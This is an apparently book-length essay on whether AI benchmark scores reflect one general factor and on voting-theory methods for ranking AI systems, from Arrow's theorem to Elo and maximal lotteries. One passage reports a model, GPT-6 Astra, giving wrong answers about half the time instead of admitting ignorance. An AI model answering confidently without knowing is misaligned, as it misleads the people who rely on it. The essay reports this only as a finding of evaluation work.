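Early studies disagreed about how many factors underlie language models' abilities. A 2023 study of 29 models found three factors, for reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. Ilić and Gignac found only one across 591 models and 12 benchmarks. *ADELE technical blog* partly attributes such conflicts to the choice of tests, which may not cover enough of what matters. More recent studies mostly find one very large factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found one across ten widely used benchmarks, and Krakauer found one across five that cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and doctoral-level science.

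| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | Share of the common factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer, all scores | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Krakauer, after removing the trend over time | 19 | 5 | 77% |

All of these shares are larger than the 40 to 60% typical of people. If the scores follow bell curves, then by the same calculation as before, one of two models picked at random from Krakauer's 19 should beat the other on all five benchmarks about two thirds of the time. For two people picked at random and given five tests that correlate at 0.3, one should beat the other on all five about a fifth of the time.

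*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) covers the scores of 84 models on a much larger set of 133 benchmarks. It tested how well some scores could be predicted from the rest, and predictions were best when each model was described by two numbers. The first number tracked general capability, and 131 of the 133 benchmarks correlated positively with it.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that follows AI progress, has used this pattern to build a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from 41 benchmarks. Few models have been tested on all of them, so Epoch AI estimates the benchmarks' relative difficulty from models tested on several. Models that do better on harder benchmarks get a higher index value. Epoch AI also fits an S-shaped curve to each benchmark, which converts an index value into the score expected of a model with that value.

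Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A model's rank in mathematics therefore predicts its rank on a coding test almost as well as its rank on another coding test does. This is perhaps the strongest evidence in the benchmark literature for a single scale.

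The common factor was smaller in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which covered a more varied collection of tests, including tests of video and computer use. The first component explained only about half of the variance, and the second was barely larger than chance would produce. Models scored high on the second component if they were good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer over many steps, but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and GPT-5 scored lowest.

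### Is the common factor weakening?

Krakauer thinks g in AI has risen and fallen. Among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, the first component explained 92% of the variance on his five benchmarks. Among seven released in the following six months, it explained 77%. He attributes the fall to companies building their models in different ways and starting to specialise.

Each group has only seven models, so the evidence is weak, and a narrower spread of scores could also explain the result. As models get close to full marks on a test, their scores bunch together, and small, mostly meaningless differences decide their order. The models in the later group were also released closer together, so they may differ less in ability. A narrower spread of ability weakens correlations even if no model specialises, just as height predicts success at basketball less well among professionals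 than among the general public.

Krakauer also argues that models specialise once the common factor is accounted for. After subtracting it from the scores, he finds that seven of the ten correlations among the remainders are negative, with an average of −0.24, and concludes that knowledge trades off against coding. But the subtraction produces negative correlations by itself. The five benchmarks count almost equally in the common factor, so a model's five remainders must add up to roughly zero, and a high remainder on one benchmark must be offset by low ones on others. If the remainders added up to exactly zero and varied equally, their average correlation would be −0.25.

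The pairs that remain positively correlated are more informative: competition mathematics with doctoral-level science, and school arithmetic with programming. This pattern fits a division between hard reasoning and routine execution, although Krakauer's test did not confirm a second factor. The test could hardly have confirmed one, because the first component accounted for 4.5 of the 5 units of variance. That left about 0.5 for the second, which needed about 1.5 to pass.

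### Why models' scores rise together

The first component might reflect a real general ability in the models, but much of it comes from how companies make them. Newer models usually do better at everything than older ones. Krakauer found that release date alone explained 47% to 72% of the variation in scores, depending on the benchmark. Epoch warns that its own correlations have the same problem, since models from 2025 will beat models from 2019 on almost any test.

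Krakauer still found 77% after removing the trend over time, so the common factor isn't only due to when models were released. However, models released in the same month can differ enormously in size and in the computing power used to train them. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that the comprehension factor in the early study of 29 models had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of model size. Different companies also train on overlapping internet text and try to improve on the same well-known benchmarks.

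Epoch describes two extreme possibilities. In a "deep" world, one ability governs how well a model does at tasks that seem unrelated, and raising it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and companies do all of it because customers want every ability. Benchmark scores would look nearly the same in both worlds.

Suppose three companies spend one, two and four million dollars on mathematics training and the same amounts on coding. If each doubling of spending adds 10 points, their models might score 50, 60 and 70 in both subjects. The two sets of scores correlate perfectly, even though learning mathematics didn't help any of the models to code. We would find this out only if the third company moved all its coding money into mathematics and its model's coding score dropped.

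That is why the second component matters more than its size suggests. Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, and its models became good at it but not exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch takes this as mild evidence that we live in a contingent world. It also mentions that companies pay for a lot of specialised training data, which they would have less reason to do if one kind of training improved everything.

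Whether the link between abilities is deep or contingent affects Chalmers's argument about two capacities, one that improves itself and one that we care about. If the link is deep, a model that became much better at programming would probably also become better at persuasion and strategy. If it is contingent, someone would have to train the model for those separately, although a model that was good enough at programming might do that work itself. In either case, Epoch expects models to keep improving across a fairly wide range of abilities as long as funding for training continues.

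### Models can all be uneven in the same way

Even a perfect correlation between abilities across models would not show that any model is equally strong in all of them. Suppose three models and a person take a test of factual recall and a test of visual puzzles.

| | Recall | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 60 | 10 |
| Model 2 | 75 | 25 |
| Model 3 | 90 | 40 |
| Person | 50 | 80 |

Among the three models, recall and puzzle scores rise together perfectly, and one number ranks them all. But all three are much better at recall than at puzzles, and none dominates the person or is dominated by the person. Principal component analysis doesn't show this because it first subtracts each test's average. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* makes the broader point that the g factor is a feature of a population and doesn't measure how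 general any one member is.

So the large common factors in AI benchmarks support ranking language models that companies have built in similar ways, but they provide very little evidence about how to rank a model against a human. Every variance share in the table of AI studies is compatible with what Chilson and Schwitzgebel call strange intelligence, a mix of superhuman and subhuman abilities.

### The profiles of current models

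The strongest models are now so close together that their order changes with the subject. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Epoch's index in September 2026 with 166, two points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On Epoch's indexes for single subjects, Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167.

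Astra doesn't even beat its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at everything. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, found that Astra did much better on long office projects overall but presented its work less well. Its abilities are also uneven in a way that would be odd in a person. OpenAI reports in its announcement of *GPT-6 Astra* that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. But on the factual questions it didn't get right in Artificial Analysis's test, it gave a wrong answer about half the time instead of admitting that it didn't know.

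Two newer models have since overtaken these. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch's index in November 2026 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra later that month, and Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked it just behind Fable 5.2 overall. Each model again scored higher than the other in some subjects.

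| Type of test | Leader of the two |
|---|---|
| Scientific research workflows | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Interactive 3D scenes | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Planning for robots | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Reasoning in physics | Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Factual knowledge | Claude Fable 5.2 |

Many of these gaps are small. In the robotics test, for example, Astra scored 79 and Fable scored 75. Neither model scores higher on every test, but averaging their results loses little information when the scores are this close.

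The gap between test results and useful work is more serious. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried these two models and four others on tasks that Epoch's staff do. None of the six, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch sets for an employee. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. This is one person's judgement, but it is consistent with Hong's result.

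The index also can't measure how large an improvement is. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares it to IQ, where the size of each step depends on modelling assumptions. Fable 5.2's 8-point lead over the first GPT-6 Astra therefore may not represent the same difference in ability as 8 points lower on the scale.

### Scoring a system on ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, starts from a list of human abilities rather than from existing benchmarks. It counts an AI as artificial general intelligence (AGI) if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of an educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which grew out of Carroll's hierarchy and which many IQ tests now follow. The paper scores models on ten abilities, each worth up to 10 points.

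| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving knowledge | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 scores higher than GPT-4 on seven of the ten abilities on this list and ties on the other three, so here abilities did mostly rise together. But GPT-5's scores are no more even than GPT-4's. It has full marks in two abilities and still has zero for storing new long-term memories. A person with that profile would have severe amnesia, which nobody could tell from the total of 57%. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to plain averages for this reason and proposes scores that penalise weak abilities more heavily. GPT-5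 is more than a year old, so its scores don't describe the current models.

The list is biased towards the ways that people differ. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) explains that Hendrycks and colleagues started with sixteen broad human abilities described by psychologists and left out six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch, to get their ten. The original sixteen came from factor analyses of people, and machines' abilities may vary in other ways. The scores also stop at 10, so a model with full marks for mathematics gains nothing by solving problems that no person has solved. An educated adult can therefore dominate GPT-5 on this list while knowing much less.

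*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) suggests keeping the profile and comparing it with people's results. Researchers would give the same tasks to AI systems and a sample of humans, then find where each system ranks among the humans in ten faculties, such as reasoning and attention. One imaginary system in the proposal is below the median person in at least one faculty, another is above the median in all ten, and a third is in the top 1% in all ten. Few people would be above the median in all ten, only about one in 28 if the faculties correlated at 0.3.

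## Whether many results can be combined into one ranking

Most minds are ahead of others in some abilities and behind in others, so ranking them means combining conflicting results. For example, each of the imaginary systems X, Y and Z from the first table is best at one of three tasks and worst at another. With equal weights, they all average 70. If the first task counts for half and the others for a quarter each, X scores 75, Y scores 70 and Z scores 65. Y comes first and X last if the second task counts for half instead, and Z comes first and Y last if the third does.

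The other three orders are possible too. With weights of 45%, 15% and 40%, for example, X comes first with 76, Z second with 69 and Y third with 65. So whoever chooses the weights can put these three systems in any order. But W, which scored 95 on every task, comes first under any positive weights.

### Letting each task vote

An evaluator who doesn't want to choose weights could treat each task as a voter that ranks the systems by their marks.

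| Voter | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | W | X | Y | Z |
| Task 2 | W | Y | Z | X |
| Task 3 | W | Z | X | Y |

X, Y and Z form the same cycle as in their three-round matches, and each win is by two votes to one. The French mathematician Condorcet described this kind of cycle in 1785. Each voter's ranking is transitive, and the cycle appears only when we count majorities. W beats each of the others by three votes to none.

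Such a cycle requires a lot of disagreement between tasks. If three systems were ranked at random on each of three tasks, the chance of a cycle would be 1 in 18. With a very large number of tasks, it would be about 9%. The chance also grows with the number of systems. But when systems that are better at one task tend to be better at others, as is the case with language models, the rankings agree much more often than they would by chance, so cycles should be rarer.

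Voting still involves weights, because counting each task once is a choice to weight them equally. If someone split the first task into three similar ones, X would beat Z by three votes to two, and the order X, Y, Z would replace the cycle.

### Arrow's theorem

In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no cleverer way of counting votes can remove the problem entirely. He considered methods that turn the voters' rankings into one overall ranking, and asked for five things:

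1. The method works whatever rankings the voters submit.
2. The result is a transitive ranking of all the candidates, possibly with ties.
3. If every voter prefers one candidate to another, so does the overall ranking (unanimity).
4. The order of two candidates depends only on how the voters rank those two (independence).
5. No single voter's preferences always decide the result (no dictator).

With at least three candidates and a finite number of voters, no method meets all five conditions. Majority voting fails the second because it can produce cycles. Ranking the candidates by the first task alone meets the first four but fails the fifth, because it makes that task a dictator. Dominance fails only the second, because it leaves X, Y and Z unranked.

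When tasks take the place of voters, Arrow's theorem limits what an evaluator can guarantee across all possible sets of results. A particular set may still be easy to combine. If five benchmarks rank a group of models in the same order, majority voting returns that order. The theorem isn't an objection to W either, because its unanimity condition requires W to come first. A critic can therefore use the theorem to argue that no fixed voting rule will rank every collection of minds fairly, but not that one mind can't be ahead of all the others.

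The theorem also applies only to methods that start from rankings. An evaluator who uses the marks can rank by a weighted average, which is transitive, respects unanimity, has no dictator and compares X with Y using only their own marks. But the evaluator must choose the weights, which determine how many marks on one task are worth ten marks on another.

Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, describe AgentBench, a benchmark that sets its weights by formula. It tests language models on eight practical tasks, such as using a database and shopping online, and divides each task's scores by the average score on that task. The weights therefore depend on which models take the test. The scores of X, Y and Z average 70 on every task, so by this formula they tie. Suppose a newcomer scores 70, 10 and 70, and the evaluators recalculate the weights.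 The average on the second task falls to 55, so that task counts for about a quarter more than before, and the order of the original three becomes Y, Z, X even though their own scores haven't changed.

### Infinitely many voters

Arrow's theorem doesn't hold for infinitely many voters, and Samuel Alexander's *Intelligence via ultrafilters* takes advantage of this. He imagines an infinite list of environments that vote on which of two agents is more intelligent. Each environment votes for the agent that earns more reward in it, or for a tie if they earn the same. This avoids the numerical weights that Legg and Hutter gave to environments.

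To count the votes, he uses an ultrafilter, which is a rule about which groups of environments are decisive, meaning that they settle the question when they agree. It has four parts:

1. The empty group is not decisive.
2. Any group that contains a decisive group is also decisive.
3. The overlap of two decisive groups is decisive.
4. If a group is not decisive, the group of all the other environments is.

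These rules guarantee a transitive ranking. Suppose A outperforms B throughout one decisive group, and B outperforms C throughout another. The overlap of the two groups is also decisive, and A outperforms C everywhere in it, so A ranks above C.

Majority voting among three tasks breaks the third rule. X beats Y on tasks 1 and 3, and Y beats Z on tasks 1 and 2. Each pair of tasks is a majority, but they share only task 1, which is not a majority by itself. If task 1 alone were decisive, it would be a dictator. The four rules always produce a dictator when there are finitely many tasks, but not necessarily when there are infinitely many. Mathematicians have proved that some ultrafilters have no single decisive task.

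The result is a complete ranking of all agents that has no dictator and doesn't change when a new agent arrives. But nobody can use it because, as Samuel Alexander points out, the existence proofs don't construct an ultrafilter of this kind, and nobody can ever exhibit one.

An ultrafilter without a dictator doesn't avoid arbitrary choices either. Suppose A does better in every even-numbered environment and B in every odd-numbered one. One of these groups must be decisive, and the rules allow either. The ultrafilter also ignores any finite number of environments, so doing better in the first billion wouldn't affect A's ranking.

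Another consequence is that specialists can't rank higher by combining. Suppose A succeeds only in environments where the first observation is an even number, and B succeeds only in the others. A team that acted as A when the first observation was even and as B otherwise would succeed everywhere. But Samuel Alexander proves that his method always ranks such a team equal to one of its members. That seems wrong for a measure of general intelligence, and he accepts that the method may be too monolithic to capture real intelligence.

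The method also ignores the size of a lead, so beating a rival by 10,000 points in an environment counts no more than beating it by a tiny fraction of a point. He replies that the size of a reward means little, because for every environment there is another with the same rules but rewards 10,000 times as large. If environments can also punish, an agent that stops playing once it has earned one point avoids later losses but gives up later gains. He says that whether it is more intelligent than an agent that plays on depends on how much risk we want to take. The choice of ultrafilter therefore includes a judgement about risk as well as about which environments matter.

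### Who wins the pentathlon?

Evaluators have only finitely many tests, so they must give up at least one of Arrow's conditions. Lanctot and colleagues illustrate the options with three athletes who compete in archery, basketball, cycling, synchronised swimming and tennis. Each event ranks the athletes, even though adding a cycling time to a number of baskets makes no sense.

| First | Second | Third | Number of events |
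|---|---|---|---|
| C | A | B | 2 |
| A | B | C | 1 |
| B | C | A | 1 |
| A | C | B | 1 |

C finishes ahead of A in three of the five events, and ahead of B in three of the five. Voting theorists call someone who beats every rival in this way a Condorcet winner. But A and C tie under several common methods. If only first places count, they have two each. Under the Borda count, which here gives two points for first place and one for second, A and C get 6 points each and B gets 3. A and C also have equal Elo ratings, because A beats B in four events, which makes up for losing to C.

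The Borda count fails Arrow's independence condition because the ranking of A and C depends on whether B, a weaker athlete, takes part. A and C are level when B competes, but if B withdrew, C would lead A by three events to two.

If an agent wins on one set of tasks and also on a second, separate set, we would expect it to win on the two sets combined. The Borda count guarantees this, but it doesn't always choose the Condorcet winner when there is one. No voting rule can guarantee both without using chance.

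In practice, the choice of rule may not much affect which program comes first. Lanctot and colleagues applied nine voting methods to eight programs that had learned to play 54 Atari video games. No two games ranked the programs in the same order, but all nine methods put Rainbow first. Rainbow was also the Condorcet winner.

The methods disagreed mainly about a program called A3C, which came anywhere from second to fifth. It won many games outright, so it did best under the methods that reward first places most. A3C was built on a different principle from the other seven programs, which were all versions of a single design. This fits the evidence from language models, where a common scale works well for systems built in similar ways. The more a system differs from the rest, the more its rank may depend on how we combine the results.

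### When an entrant has copies

Entering one competitor twice can break the tie between A and C under Elo. Suppose B enters the pentathlon under two names, and the two entries tie in every event. A now wins 10 of its 15 comparisons and C wins 9, so Elo ranks A first, although C still beats every rival head to head. If A had entered twice instead, C would have come first.

Adding copies of a player can also make Elo's predictions less accurate. In another example from Lanctot and colleagues, A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. If all three play each other equally often, Elo gives A about a 78% chance against C, which is already too low. With ten copies of B, the estimate falls to about 63%, because most games now involve a copy of B, and A and C do almost equally well in those games. AI companies often release several similar versions of a model,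 so an evaluator could easily run into this problem.

Elo may still be a sensible choice. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026) compared methods for choosing which task and which two agents to test next, and measured how quickly each method's ranking approached the correct one. Elo was consistently reliable, although a newer voting-based method did significantly better on Atari results. However, the simulated tests began with a correct ranking and generated each task's ranking as a noisy version of it. They show that Elo can find a single ranking efficiently when one exists, but they are not evidence that one exists for minds in general.

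### Sets of winners

Another response to cycles is to drop the requirement of a single winner. Suppose two players each secretly name a system, and the player whose system wins on more tasks scores the difference in tasks won. If they can name only X, Y or Z, the game is rock-paper-scissors, and the only safe strategy is to name each a third of the time. If they can also name W, they should always name W.

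Voting theorists call this safe mixture a maximal lottery, and every system in it counts as a winner. If there is a Condorcet winner, it is the only system in the lottery, but a cycle at the top produces several winners with no order among them. Adding a copy of X would not change the shares of Y and Z, because the copy would split X's third of the lottery with X.

An evaluator can sort all the systems into levels by removing the winners and repeating the process. When Lanctot and colleagues did this with AgentBench results for 25 language models, each of the top six levels contained a single model, with GPT-4 first. On the seventh level, no model beat all the rest, and ChatGLM and text-bison-001 shared nearly all of the lottery's probability. The levels separated text-bison-001 from the sixth model, text-davinci-002, even though their overall benchmark scores were nearly equal, within 0.07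 of each other.

David Balduzzi and colleagues, who split payoff matrices into transitive and cyclic parts, had proposed a related method called Nash averaging. It uses a game in which one player chooses agents to get high scores and an opponent chooses tasks to keep the scores low. An agent's rating is its average score on the opponent's mixture of tasks. Copying an agent or a task doesn't change the ratings, but the opponent may ignore most of the tasks.

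On the Atari results, Nash averaging used only four of the 54 games and produced a four-way tie for first place. After Lanctot and colleagues added scores for humans and for random play, the method used a different set of four games, which shared only Breakout with the first, and humans replaced one of the programs in the tie. On AgentBench, it put 86.5% of the weight on online shopping, the one task where GPT-4 did not come first, and rated GPT-4 equal to the older GPT-3.5-turbo. Looking for a strong system's worst task is a good way to find weaknesses, as the attacks on KataGo showed, but the result is a poor measure of how the system usually performs.

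Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, extended protection against copies to games with any number of players, including games where the players' interests partly coincide. They apply this idea to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers to a prompt. They treat it as a game with three players, two who choose models and one who chooses the prompt. Their method has three steps:

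1. Find joint plans for all the players, which may involve chance, such that no player would gain by switching to any one fixed choice.
2. Among these plans, select the one that makes switching as costly as possible.
3. Rate each choice by how much a player would gain or lose on average by switching to it.

In the game where each player names W, X, Y or Z, the plan is for both to name W, so W is rated 0. A player who switched to X, Y or Z would lose on all three tasks, so each of those systems is rated −3. The method ranks W first, with the three systems in the cycle tied below it.

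With these ratings, nobody could raise a model's standing on Chatbot Arena by submitting a thousand copies of a prompt that suits it. But Lanctot and colleagues object that ignoring copies of tasks leaves evaluators no way to give important tasks more weight. A thousand similar prompts might come from one person trying to manipulate the ratings or from a thousand people who need the same kind of help. The ratings would be the same in both cases, so an evaluator who cares about the difference needs information beyond the results.

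Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning*, identify a separate set of winners for each context, such as a prompt, a language or a group of users. Their method estimates how often people in that context prefer each agent to each other agent, then finds a mixture of agents in the same way as for a maximal lottery. The agents in the mixture are the winners. People usually compare only a few of the available agents, so the method also corrects for which comparisons they had the chance to make.

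To ensure a unique and stable answer, the method adds a penalty that usually spreads the mixture across more agents, so an agent can count as a winner more easily. Suppose there are only two agents and 60% of people prefer the first. A maximal lottery would select only the first. With a common form of the penalty, at a strength of 0.5, the mixture gives 70% to the first agent and 30% to the second, so the second also counts as a winner even though most people prefer the first.

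### Inconsistent judges

Evaluators often use a language model to judge which of two open-ended answers is better, but a single judge's verdicts can be intransitive, as when it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) used two models to compare answers from three others, a pair at a time, and counted how often the verdicts were intransitive.

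| Differences among the three models compared | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Both large | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| First large, second small | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| First small, second large | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| Both small | 8.5% | 20.9% |

A judge that picked winners at random would produce a cycle 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo was only slightly more consistent than chance. GPT-4-Turbo did much better and contradicted itself most when the models it compared were similar. Both judges are now old, and the difference between them suggests that stronger judges contradict themselves less.

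When Xu and colleagues averaged the stronger judge's verdicts over all the questions, the cycles disappeared, and they found no case among 20 models where A beat B overall, B beat C and C beat A. But the sizes of the wins still didn't fit a single scale, so when they ranked the models by their results against one fixed opponent, the order depended on the opponent. Comparing every pair instead raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking, which is based on human votes, from 0.950 to 0.964.

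Part of the inconsistency comes from the order in which the judge sees the two answers, so evaluators often show them in both orders. Rewording the instructions seems to help less. *ELSPR* (2025) reports that earlier work tried six prompt templates with only limited improvement.

The way evaluators use a judge's scores can also create cycles. A model that scores an answer from 1 to 9 gives each possible score a probability. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tests several ways of using these probabilities to compare two answers. One is to pick the answer with the higher average score, which can't produce a cycle. Another is to pick the answer more likely to get the higher score if one score is drawn at random for each. This is the rule of the dice game, so it can produce a cycle. With GPT-4o as the judge, the first rule chose the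 right answer 88.0% of the time on one benchmark and the second 87.8%, so using averages to avoid cycles did not reduce accuracy there.

People often disagree about answers too. Wang and colleagues used a set of 1,814 comparisons with human verdicts, and the judges unanimously chose a winner in only 1,132 of them. There were fewer than two verdicts per comparison on average, so some of these unanimous choices came from a single judge. When people disagree, their majority preferences can form a cycle, as the majorities of tasks did for X, Y and Z, even if each person's preferences are transitive.

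### Choosing a method for a purpose

Evaluators have to decide what kind of answer they need and which drawbacks they can accept.

| Method | What it gives | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | A full ranking | Someone must choose the weights |
| Borda count or Elo | A full ranking | Other entrants, including copies, can change the order |
| Majority vote between pairs | A winner, if one beats every rival | There may be no winner |
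| Maximal lottery | One or more winners | It ignores how large the lead is on each task |
| Nash averaging | Ratings, often tied at the top | A few tasks may decide everything |
| Deviation ratings | Ratings, with ties for some cycles | Frequent tasks get no extra weight |
| Ma and colleagues' method | Winners for each context | There is no overall ranking |

If the purpose is prediction, the choice of ranking method isn't arbitrary, because evaluators can test which method predicts better. Lanctot and colleagues ranked players of Diplomacy, a seven-player board game of alliances and betrayals, using about 28,000 online games. They then checked how well the rankings predicted the order of finish in 3,000 other games. A method that counts how many rivals each player beats head to head made fewer errors than Elo, while the Borda count made more.

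Someone choosing a system for a job can base the weights on that job. If a mark is worth the same on every task, a company that spends half its time on the first task and a quarter on each of the others has a good reason to rank X above Z, while a company that spends half its time on the third task has an equally good reason to rank Z above X. Both companies would do better with W. But someone who says that X is simply more intelligent than Z has no particular job in mind, so there is nothing to determine the weights.
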